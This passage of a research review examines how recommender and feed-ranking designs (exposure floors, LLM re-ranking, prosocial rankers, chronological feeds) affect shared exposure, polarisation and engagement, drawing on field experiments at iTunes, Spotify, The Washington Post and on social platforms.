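The average floor changes nothing, because showing the film to its existing fan already satisfies it. De Pasquale and colleagues also describe a floor for each user, which affects Tom but lowers total utility by 15%.

It also matters what the floor measures. In another example, a platform serves two groups of 100 users and one group of 10, and shows each user one recommendation. Creator 1 appeals to the large groups, creator 2 mainly to the small one, and creator 3 to almost nobody. If the platform maximises utility, creator 2 gets less than 5% of the exposure and will probably leave, since creators in this model rarely stay with less than 10%. The small group would then get content with a relevance of 0.2 instead of 0.9.

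With their figures, guaranteeing every creator 12% of exposure reduces immediate utility by 16%, mostly because 25 people have to see creator 3. A floor on opportunity, which is exposure divided by relevance, can give creator 2 the same 12% while reducing utility by only 4%, because it requires very little exposure for content that nobody wants. That makes it attractive for keeping niche creators, but less suitable for a social goal that involves content people aren't yet interested in. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly note that the platform may need the exposure floor if creator 3 is the only one who represents some viewpoint.

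A live service can't solve a large optimisation problem on every visit. A practical substitute sets a target for a period and raises the scores of any group that falls behind:

adjusted score = relevance + g × (exposure due by now − exposure received so far)

The second term applies only when it is positive, and g sets how strongly the system reacts. If West African films should get 1,000 views in a day but have had 350 by the halfway point, they are 150 behind. With g at 0.001, each film's score rises by 0.15. For Maria, Film C rises from 0.70 to 0.85, enough to pass B but not A. De Pasquale and colleagues explain that this method began as a rule of thumb and that later work derived it from the constrained problem.

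The rule is a weighted sum whose weight adjusts during the day. It can work despite Singh and colleagues' result because average exposure, unlike their measure of unfairness, is a plain sum over items.

### Asking a language model to re-rank

All these methods need someone to turn the goal into numbers. With a language model, a designer can describe the goal in words. Ghasemian and colleagues tested this on 9,848 viewing sessions from 97 American YouTube users. Each session consisted of ten videos a person had watched in a row, mostly or partly about politics and society, and the 30 videos YouTube recommended when an automated account replayed the same history.

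Three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8) read summaries of the videos and reordered the 30 candidates. A plain prompt asked only for personalisation. A socially guided prompt also asked for a broader range of topics and political positions, and for conspiratorial or extreme videos to go lower. The main results cover sessions with a right-leaning history, because there were far fewer on the left. Each figure is the probability that a video of the kind named ranks above one that isn't, so 0.5 is what chance would give:

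| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Plain prompt | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest in meaning to what the user watched next | 0.50 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.51–0.55 |
| On the user's main recent topics | 0.51 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.24–0.43 |

The plain prompt made the lists more relevant, but it also moved politically like-minded videos up with all three models and problematic videos up with two of them. The guided prompt moved problematic videos well below their place in YouTube's order. It also reversed much of the political narrowing, although the top ten was no more politically varied than YouTube's.

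The guided prompt lost most of the relevance that the plain prompt had gained, but it still matched or slightly beat YouTube's own order. YouTube could still lose engagement by adopting it. Relevance here means similarity to the next video watched, and YouTube's order scores at chance on this measure because the platform optimises for other things. In the 1.1% of sessions where the next video watched was itself among the 30 candidates, YouTube ranked it well above chance. Only a test on a live feed can show how people would respond to the reordered lists.

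A designer who relies on a prompt also depends on safeguards that the model's maker controls. GPT-5.6 Sol was the model that did not promote problematic videos under the plain prompt, and the researchers could not determine why. In a separate experiment, it declined 590 of 600 requests for partisan content. A model update could therefore change the ranking even if the prompt stayed the same.

### Editing what a recommender has learned

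Another option is to change how the recommender represents its users. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a matrix factorisation model on about 40,000 French Twitter users and the websites they had linked to in 23.5 million tweets. The model received no information about anyone's politics. It described each user and each website with 12 numbers, two of which tracked political position: one was high for people on the left and the other for people on the right. Age and gender had much weaker links with any of the 12.

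The researchers then shrank those two numbers in steps, for both users and websites. The model multiplies a user's number by a website's, so halving both leaves a quarter of the original influence. When they removed the two numbers, the share of correct guesses among the top ten recommendations fell for users across the political spectrum, with losses that ranged from 0.02 on the right to 0.11 on the far left. If far-left users started near the model's overall score of 0.35, they lost almost a third of their accuracy, though Faverjon and colleagues call the losses marginal.

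The recommendations moved towards the political centre for every group. Partisan sites disappeared and the mainstream outlets that everyone was already getting took up more of each list, so each user's recommendations became less varied. Shared exposure probably rose, though the study did not measure overlap between users. A designer who follows Sunstein might welcome the common outlets but regret that people on the left and right no longer came across each other's media, or even their own.

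*Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) uses a learned political map to find people whose politics differ from the reader's, then recommends articles they have read. The resulting lists kept a wide range of biases without relying heavily on extreme ones, though the paper compared the method only with simple baselines. A method like this gives each reader something unfamiliar, but the unfamiliar articles may well differ from one reader to another.

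### Coordinating users' lists

Most of these methods build each user's list separately, which is a problem when the goal is shared exposure. Suppose Maria and Tom each get one film. Maria's favourite is X, with a relevance of 0.8, and Tom's is Y, also with 0.8. Both would give film Z 0.7, and the designer values a film in common at 0.3:

| Maria's film | Tom's film | Utility | Value of sharing | Total |
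|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Z | Y | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| X | Z | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Z | Z | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Showing Z in both lists is best, but a re-ranker that works on one list at a time won't find this solution. Starting from the favourites, changing either list alone makes the total worse, so the system has to change both together.

Randomised rankings have a related problem. If Maria and Tom must each see film Z with probability 0.5 each day, separate draws show it to both of them on a quarter of days. Using one draw for both raises this to half, and alternating between them lowers it to zero. All three policies satisfy the exposure constraint and have the same utility, so the linear program does not favour the single draw, even though it produces a common experience.

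Interleaved promotion doesn't coordinate lists either, since it orders the promoted films by each user's taste. Some systems do track what other users have seen. *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a language model scores relevance and a re-ranker then fills each list place by place, taking into account the exposure that items received from earlier users. It improved both accuracy and fairness to items on four datasets. But it is designed to spread exposure more evenly, so it uses the record of earlier users' lists to make later lists differ from them. A designer who wanted shared exposure would need to reverse that rule, and whichever items came up early might then become the common ones by accident.

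It is easier to choose the common items before personalising anything. Editors could propose a few candidates, and the system could calculate how much relevance users would lose in total with each one. Film Z reduces relevance by 0.1 each for Maria and Tom, or 0.2 in total. A film that Maria loved as much as X but Tom rated at 0.4 would reduce it by 0.4 in total, so Z is the better choice. Z then has a social value of 1 for everyone, and a reserved place or a floor for each user is enough to put it in every list, while the rest of each list can stay personal.

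## What personalisation does to what real users have in common

Whether personalisation leaves people with more or less in common depends on what they would have seen otherwise. If Maria and Tom would each have searched a huge catalogue alone, they would have had little in common, and a recommender might lead both of them to the same artist. If both would have seen the same chart of popular items, giving them separate lists will almost certainly reduce the overlap. Studies of real users have compared personalisation with both alternatives.

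### Consuming more and consuming more alike

*Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) followed people who installed a free add-on for iTunes, Apple's music player, in 2007. While a song played, the add-on suggested six similar artists. Users could also visit a website to see what people with similar libraries were playing.

When someone registered, the add-on uploaded the history of their music library, so the researchers could see what the person had added before getting any recommendations. They compared 858 people who registered in March with 858 similar people who registered from May onwards. January and February were the "before" period, and March and April the "after" period. Two users counted as having something in common if both added at least one song by the same artist in the same period.

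| | Pairs with an artist in common, before | Pairs with an artist in common, after | Songs added, before | Songs added, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with recommendations | 24% | 46% | 97,226 | 173,088 |
| Users without | 20% | 20% | 106,431 | 97,553 |

The users with recommendations added 78% more songs than before, which would give them more in common even if their tastes stayed the same. If two people each pick ten artists at random from 1,000 equally popular ones, the chance that they share at least one is about 10%. If they pick twenty each, it is about 33%.

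To remove this effect, Hosanagar and colleagues drew random samples of the later songs, so that the group's total matched its total in the earlier period. The share of pairs with an artist in common then rose from 24% to 35%, instead of to 46%. After subtracting the change among users without recommendations, the increase was 10 percentage points instead of 23. Slightly more than half of the increase therefore came from consuming more, and the rest from choosing a more similar mix of artists.

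The Gini coefficient across artists fell from 0.906 to 0.877, and users added songs by more artists than before, so they did not simply converge on a few hits. Users whose tastes had been far apart also moved closer together.

The add-on's design helps explain this. It relied mostly on musical similarity between artists, and everyone who played the same artist got the same six suggestions. Modern feeds are much more personal because they rank items using each user's whole history, so the result may not apply to them.

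People also chose when to register, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. This is less worrying because the groups' trends did not differ significantly between January and February, and members of the comparison group changed in a similar way when they later registered.

A bigger problem is that about half of the users uninstalled the add-on before the study ended, and the main analysis left them out. In a second analysis, the researchers replaced them with users who had no recommendations, assuming that people who quit went back to their old habits. This cut the gain in pairs with an artist in common from 23 points to 11, and the part due to a more similar mix from 10 points to 4. On the researchers' main measure, which compares the proportions of songs that users take from each artist, the mix effect was no longer statistically significant.

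### Personalised lists against popular ones

The iTunes users without the add-on had found music in other ways. A later experiment on Spotify compared personalised podcast recommendations with a list of popular podcasts. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed data on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. In one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

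Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, it reduced the variety of categories in each person's listening, measured by entropy, by 11.5%. But listeners differed more from each other. The typical distance between a person's mix of 13 categories and the group's average mix rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. Listening also spread more evenly over the 1,000 most popular podcasts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.642 with personalisation and 0.692 without it.

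This is consistent with the iTunes result. The popular list gave everyone in a demographic group the same ten podcasts, so exposure was shared by design, and personalisation reduced some of that sharing. Increased consumption also did less to give users something in common on Spotify than on iTunes, because the extra streams came from more people trying podcasts, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

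The personalised list attracted people who would not otherwise have listened, and they may have had narrower interests, which could bias the comparison of individual diversity. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for people who would have listened under either list, and found that personalisation made their listening less varied too. The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the experiment. But Spotify briefly removed the row and later gave the personalised version to everyone, so the follow-up can't show what years of personalised listening would do.

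Holtz and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which introducing a recommender reduced aggregate diversity and either maintained or increased individual diversity. They attribute the contrast to differences in the algorithms, settings and measures. Their Spotify study compared podcast categories, whereas most earlier work had counted sales of individual products.

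In more recent experiments, personalisation also moves attention away from the biggest hits. In *When Personalization Expands Markets*, Sohn, Kim and Lee (2026) compared popularity-based and personalised recommendations for 400,000 users of a platform that releases content in episodes. Over 91 days, personalisation increased engagement, paid consumption and the uptake of new titles among the 714 on offer, and made consumption less concentrated. The researchers argue that people can easily add a series without giving up another because an episode takes little commitment and there are gaps between releases.

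Lower concentration reduces average overlap when each person consumes a fixed number of titles, but here people consumed more. Two users share about K²/N titles on average, where K is the number each person consumes and N is the effective number of titles. If K and N both rose by 20%, two users would share 20% more titles (1.44/1.2). If K rose by 20% and N by 60%, they would share 10% fewer (1.44/1.6). The reported rise in engagement and fall in concentration are compatible with either outcome.

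Improving personalisation can have a similar effect to introducing it. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which a better recommender moved plays from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. The proposed explanation is that a better system learns more from limited data and so depends less on popularity. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of Netflix viewing to estimate that returning to popularity ranking, or to traditional matrix factorisation, would make consumption much less diverse. In news, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that readers with personalised recommendations explored a broader range of articles each day and clicked on less popular ones.

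### AI answers at The Washington Post

The most detailed recent evidence on what readers have in common comes from a search engine, not a recommender. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its own website from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The newspaper assigned each of 37,561 readers to a group when they first searched the site. The 26,639 readers in the control group got an ordinary ranked list of articles. The other 10,922 got the same kind of list with an AI-written answer above it, which summarised articles from the archive and cited up to five of them.

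The experiment shows how changing the way a service delivers information can affect what its users have in common. It can't show what a personalised feed does to shared exposure, because readers in both groups chose what to search for and the experiment did not compare personalised results with unpersonalised ones.

The researchers used software to divide the news into 58 topics. They defined the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the control group as shared information. An article that was 60% about shared topics added 0.6 to a reader's shared consumption and 0.4 to their other consumption. They counted an AI answer as one article whose topic mix was the average of the articles it cited.

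| | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Information on other topics per reader | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Readers who got something mainly about a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| The same, counting only opened articles | 36.9% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| The same, counting only opened articles | 4.58 | 4.61 |

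Shared information per reader rose by 69%, and it reached 55% of readers instead of 37%. The typical reader's consumption also covered more topics. Lee and colleagues calculated the effective numbers from entropy, using only readers with at least two articles or answers. Personal breadth and common ground increased together, the opposite of what people who worry about filter bubbles would predict.

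The gain in reach disappears when only opened articles count, with shared topics reaching slightly fewer readers with AI answers (35.1%) than without them (36.9%). The answers themselves account for 98% of the rise in shared information.

AI answers raised the reach of shared topics so much largely because many people search without opening anything. Only 60% of control readers measurably consumed anything after their first search, compared with 89% of readers with AI answers. Among those who did, shared topics reached 61% of the control group and 62% of the group with AI answers. The higher reach therefore came almost entirely from giving information to people who would otherwise have left with none.

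The same applies to overlap between pairs of readers. Across all pairs, the average overlap more than tripled, from 0.045 to 0.154 articles' worth of information. But a pair counts as zero if either reader consumed nothing. Without those pairs, the average rose by roughly 55%, from about 0.12 to 0.19. Lee and colleagues also tested whether the remaining pairs had a more similar mix of topics, regardless of how much they consumed. Similarity rose when the measure used each article's full range of topics, but fell when it used a single topic per article.

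Shared topics also made up a smaller part of what people consumed, 46% instead of 50%, because information on other topics grew even faster. In the iTunes study, people had more in common partly because they consumed more and partly because their choices became more alike. At The Washington Post, the main reason was the larger volume of information.

### How much an answer should count

The size of these gains depends on counting a short AI answer as a whole article. The answers added 126 words per reader, while the articles opened by readers in that group contained 1,827. Answers therefore made up about 6% of the words but 42% of the measured consumption. If each answer counts as half an article, shared information rises by 35% instead of 69%.

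The records show that an answer appeared on the page, but not whether anyone read it. Readers probably read at least some of the answers, since time on search pages rose from 105 to 167 seconds per reader. They also searched 29% more often. After a search, they were more likely to search again straight away (22% of searches, against 10%) and less likely to open an article from the ordinary results (32%, against 53%). They still opened about 5% more articles, because they searched more and also opened articles that the answers cited.

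The increase in breadth is also partly a product of the method, because an answer that draws on five articles will usually touch more topics than any one of them. Lee and colleagues compared two randomly chosen items per reader to check that breadth did not rise simply because people consumed more, and the gap remained. But this check doesn't remove the difference between one answer and one article. When they rebuilt the topic model, which then had 72 topics, the effective number rose only from 5.74 to 6.06, so the direction of the result looks more reliable than its size.

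As with shared categories of film, two people who share a topic may have read nothing in common. The experiment also took place around a presidential election, when many readers were thinking about the same subject, but shared information still rose when the researchers excluded political topics.

The newspaper did not disclose how its software assigned readers. The proportion who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly before their first search. Lee and colleagues compared readers who entered on the same day, and adjusting for the earlier differences barely changed the results.

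### Being shown an article and reading it

An answer appearing on a page counts as exposure, while opening an article is closer to consumption. Recommenders have the same gap between what they show and what users open, and most scores for shared exposure are based only on the recommended lists. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) measured this gap on a mobile news app, using records from January to June 2026 that covered 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended articles and 17,512 clicks.

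Only 11.3% of the clicks that Park could compare with a recommendation list from the same day were on an article in that user's list. Lists of the same length drawn at random from all the articles recommended that day would have matched 9.1%, so the recommender did somewhat better than chance. But people found most of their news in other ways, with about 65% of clicks coming through headline sections and another 14% through category pages.

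Clicks were also much less varied than recommendations. The largest category made up 37% of the recommended articles and 69% of the clicks. Two clicks picked at random would fall in the same category at least 48% of the time, compared with at most 34% for two recommended articles. The app's users may therefore have had more in common than their lists suggest, at least in the kinds of news they read. These figures don't show whether users read the same stories.

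Part of the gap for individual users arises because they click on fewer articles than they are recommended. Someone with 60 recommendations and five clicks will almost inevitably have more variety in the recommendations than in the clicks. Park corrected for this by sampling as many recommended articles as each user had clicked. The average gap in entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 before the correction and 0.03 after it among users with at least five clicks. But in a group of 251 users with fuller records, the largest category still made up about 7 percentage points more of a user's clicks than of the matching recommendations.

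The app's records show which articles the system recommended, but not whether those articles appeared on the screen or whether a click came before or after that day's list. The 11.3% therefore measures how much the lists and clicks overlap, not how much the recommender influenced people.

The audit suggests looking beyond the recommender to increase shared exposure. If the headline sections show everyone the same stories, they may already provide most of what readers have in common. Adding the same article to every personalised list might reach fewer people than putting it among the headlines.

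### Whether people talk about it

Having read or heard the same thing gives two people little to bond over unless one of them brings it up. Daniel Fleder, one of the iTunes researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that commonality "means being at the office water cooler and mentioning an artist" whom a colleague also likes.

Personalisation may affect how willing people are to start that conversation. In *The Effect of Personalized Content in Media Entertainment on Engagement*, Lee and Johar (2025) ran eleven experiments on music and short videos, with 2,988 participants according to Columbia Business School's *The Silencing Effect of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025). They compared people who had personalised content, such as a Spotify playlist based on their own taste, with people who had content for a general audience or none. They then measured how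 much participants intended to discuss music or short videos in general.

The effect depended on how strongly people identified with the subject. Personalised content made casual listeners more inclined to talk about music and keen fans less inclined. Lee and Johar's explanation is that personalisation increases enjoyment but reduces people's confidence in their own knowledge. Casual listeners mainly want a pleasant topic, so the enjoyment matters more to them. Fans want to come across as knowledgeable, and a playlist put together by software can leave them feeling that they haven't done the exploring themselves.

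The experiments measured people's intentions to discuss music in general, not the conversations they later had. A fan who feels less like discussing music in general might still be glad to find that a colleague has heard the same song.

Still, the finding matters for services that want to create a common culture by placing the same items in everyone's personal list. The effect depends on people believing that the content was chosen for them, and a heading such as "Recommended for you" encourages that belief. A service that gives a million people the same song could therefore make the keenest fans among them a little less willing to start a conversation about music, and they are probably the people most likely to start one.

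## What social ranking objectives cost in engagement

Offline tests can't settle how much less people would use a service that ranked for a social goal, so several research teams have changed the feeds of real social media users. Most of the teams wanted to reduce political hostility rather than increase shared exposure, but their experiments are the best evidence on how a social objective affects engagement.

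### A contest for better rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Three came from a contest in which other researchers proposed algorithms and a panel of academics judged the entries. The organisers chose the other two.

Participants were American adults who installed a Chrome extension. When someone opened one of the three sites, the extension sent the text of the first posts, usually about 50, to the researchers' server. The server returned a changed list, which the extension displayed. Advertisements and posts without text kept their places. The control group's posts also went through the server, which returned them in the platform's order, so any delay affected everyone equally.

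The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the US presidential election. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The researchers assigned two-sevenths of participants to the control group and one-seventh to each ranker.

### How the five rankers chose posts

Two of the rankers only reorder what the platform has already selected. They use classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that rate the tone of a text. Uprank Bridging sorts posts and comments by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracts points for hostility:

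score = constructive qualities − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Each term is an average of several ratings. Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, while toxicity covers insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a moving but angry post scores 0.5 for constructive qualities, 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.2 for toxicity, and a calmer one scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The first ranker ranks the angry post higher. The second gives the angry post 0.1 and the calmer post 0.3, so it ranks the calmer post higher. Each ranker moved posts by an average of about 15 places in a list of 50.

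Diverse Approval looks for posts that people on both political sides would value. It works as follows:

1. Every few hours, it collects new posts from a fixed set of sources, such as news outlets with little political slant, civic organisations, state governors and members of Congress.
2. A language model estimates, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat would find each post, and does the same for an average Republican.
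3. A post qualifies if both scores are at least 3. Its overall score is the lower of the two.
4. When a user opens a feed, the ranker replaces every post about politics or social issues with a qualifying one. If such posts make up less than 15% of the feed, it adds more.

Because Diverse Approval uses the lower of the two parties' scores, a post that both Democrats and Republicans rate at 3 qualifies, while one that Democrats rate at 5 and Republicans at 1 does not, even though the averages are the same. Commonality penalises gaps between users in a similar way. X applies the same principle in Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Unlike Community Notes, which uses people's ratings, Diverse Approval uses a model's predictions of what people would think, and its designers did not systematically check those predictions.

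Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations about a party, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for slavery. Some of these posts come from sources the user tends to agree with, on the theory that people listen more readily to an unexpected message from their own side. Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets, half of them moderate and a quarter each from the left and right. The added stories resemble what the user has been seeing and make up at most 15% of the feed.

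### A small drop in polarisation

The researchers' main social outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and about the other one. They asked participants to rate each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and to say how comfortable they were having friends in each party. They also asked about good and bad experiences on the three platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing something "bad for the world".

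The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in the control group differed from each other. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Ranker | Affective polarisation | Quality of reported experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 (−0.062 to 0.012) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 (−0.053 to 0.021) |
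| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 (−0.045 to 0.025) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 (−0.097 to −0.031) |
| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 (−0.103 to −0.033) |
| All five together | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.038 (−0.062 to −0.014) |

Polarisation fell with every ranker, but only two of the individual results are statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show which ranker was best. On the 100-point scale, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points from around 40. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has been growing by roughly 0.6 points a year, so a 1.5-point drop would undo about two and a half years of growth. However, the interval around that estimate runs from a 3.0-point drop to a 0.1-point rise, so the rankers may have undone as much as five years of growth or none.

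People's reported experiences became slightly worse, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes. If they had applied a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, the decline in experiences would still have been significant, but the fall in polarisation would not.

Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other party's support for it. Participants also did not get measurably better at telling real news headlines from altered ones, even when their feeds contained extra news.

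### Time spent on each platform

The extension also recorded how many minutes a day people actively used each site. Here are the effects, again with 95% intervals:

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 (−0.64 to 0.04) | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.33) | −0.19 (−0.42 to 0.03) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 (−0.60 to −0.13) | 0.48 (0.31 to 0.65) | −0.22 (−0.35 to −0.09) |
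| Diverse Approval | 0.06 (−0.10 to 0.23) | −0.51 (−0.66 to −0.35) | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 (−0.63 to −0.29) | 0.36 (0.19 to 0.52) | −0.14 (−0.30 to 0.02) |
| Add News | −0.38 (−0.57 to −0.19) | 0.19 (0.00 to 0.37) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.08) |
| Published average for all five | −0.37 (−0.62 to −0.11) | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.47) | −0.20 (−0.34 to −0.05) |

These changes are small in absolute terms, but participants spent only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browser. Based on the published averages, time spent fell about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, but rose 11% on X.

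The figures for individual rankers are a safer guide than the averages. The averages match the results for the two tone-based rankers alone to within 0.001 minutes, which would be a remarkable coincidence given how differently Diverse Approval performed on X. A simple average of the five rankers gives X a gain of only 0.13 minutes.

The results don't support a single answer about how social ranking objectives affect engagement. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation and increased time on X, but reduced time on Facebook. Diverse Approval did not affect time on Facebook but reduced time on X by about a sixth. For the three platforms combined, the published estimate is a change of −0.19 minutes a day, with an interval from −0.40 to 0.03. That interval is compatible with no loss or with a loss of nearly 5%.

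The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team doesn't know why X gained engagement while the other platforms lost it, according to the project's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may not be on the Pareto frontier between business and social goals. If the same change can increase the time users spend on X and reduce hostility, then X's existing ranking could be improved for both.

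### What a browser extension can't show

The extension worked only on computers, although most social media use happens on phones. To qualify, participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Stray and colleagues argue that the effect on polarisation would be larger if the rankers also worked on phones. The effect on engagement is harder to predict. Someone who found Facebook duller in the browser could have opened the app instead, in which case time spent on Facebook fell by less than the table suggests.

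The participants were paid volunteers, recruited mostly through market research companies, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, barely half kept it for a week, and 3,739 completed the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates in all the groups, so dropout probably didn't bias the comparison, but those who stayed may not be typical users.

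Creators had no reason to adapt, as in most experiments on feeds. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to work better, because journalists and politicians would write more constructively if that won them an audience. People with less hostile feeds might also share posts that are less hostile with their friends.

But creators could learn to score well on the classifier without becoming more constructive. The team had planned to reward nuance as a seventh quality but dropped it after finding that the classifier mostly responded to comment length. On a real platform, rewarding that score would have led people to write longer comments.

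### Other experiments with feeds

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) reports an earlier experiment that used a similar extension on X alone. It was based on the idea that feeds polarise people by showing them polarising content, not simply by showing them too little from the other side. The researchers used a language model to find posts that were hostile to the other party or expressed anti-democratic attitudes, and moved these posts up or down. After ten days, moving them down had reduced the gap on the 100-point scale by 2.1 points, which is close to the 1.5 points that Stray and colleagues found and well within their interval.

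Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can test feeds there without a browser extension. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as the large platforms do, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones.

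According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement feed increased moral outrage by nearly 80% after the election, compared with the newest-first feed. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed and gave people a more accurate idea of how acceptable others found toxic posts. According to a summary of Brady and colleagues' results, the diversified feed did not significantly change partisan animosity, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

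After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This is encouraging, but enjoyment isn't the same as engagement. The study required participants to use Bluesky in certain ways, so it can't show whether those with the diversified feed would otherwise have spent less time there. The researchers also built the engagement feed themselves, and a large platform's version might be more enjoyable.

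The results for enjoyment may differ because the rankers change the feed in different ways. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people's experiences worsened mainly under Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, which insert posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The ranker that only demoted hostile posts had no significant effect on experiences. Demoting unpleasant content may therefore bother people less than adding content they didn't ask for. If so, efforts to increase shared exposure risk making experiences worse, since they usually add something to people's feeds. Diverse Approval, however, inserted posts without making reported experiences noticeably worse, although it reduced time spent on X.

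Burton and colleagues tested whether ranking affects what people believe to be true by making simple changes to how an algorithm selected content, in an experiment published at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that the alternatives could improve accuracy and reduce polarisation. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by contrast, knowledge of the news didn't improve. The two results are compatible, since a ranker can help people judge the matters discussed in their feed without teaching them about recent news.

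### Whether turning the algorithm off is enough

A simpler proposal is to remove engagement ranking and show the newest posts from the accounts each person follows. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested this on some Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different amount of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Related experiments on Facebook, which removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources, didn't change attitudes either.

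*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) shows why we can't conclude that feed algorithms have no political influence. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, chosen at random. About three-quarters of participants had previously used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and the rest had used the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching in each direction.

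| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, in standard deviations | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | No significant effect |
| Affective polarisation | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and people who saw it began to follow conservative activists. People who later turned the algorithm off still followed those accounts, so the activists' posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds.

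This helps explain the null results of Meta's experiment, which also took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. Another possible explanation is that Meta's algorithm had different effects from X's.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, notes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said engagement always falls with a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues also found lower engagement with one on X, but the drop was small and not quite statistically significant. Paying participants to stay on their assigned feed may have made the drop smaller, though the payment didn't require them to use X more than they wanted to.

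### Australia's choice of default

In November 2026, Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which will give users more control over their feeds. Under the government's proposal, set out in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, platforms must notify users and let them choose whether the feed that opens first includes recommended content or shows only the friends and creators they follow. This is narrower than the switch to chronological feeds by default that some coverage described.

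GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that the second option determines which accounts supply the posts, but not their order. A platform could still rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement. The government has not yet written the detailed rules, and has announced a 12-month transition for the wider law. The maximum penalty for breaching the duty of care is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

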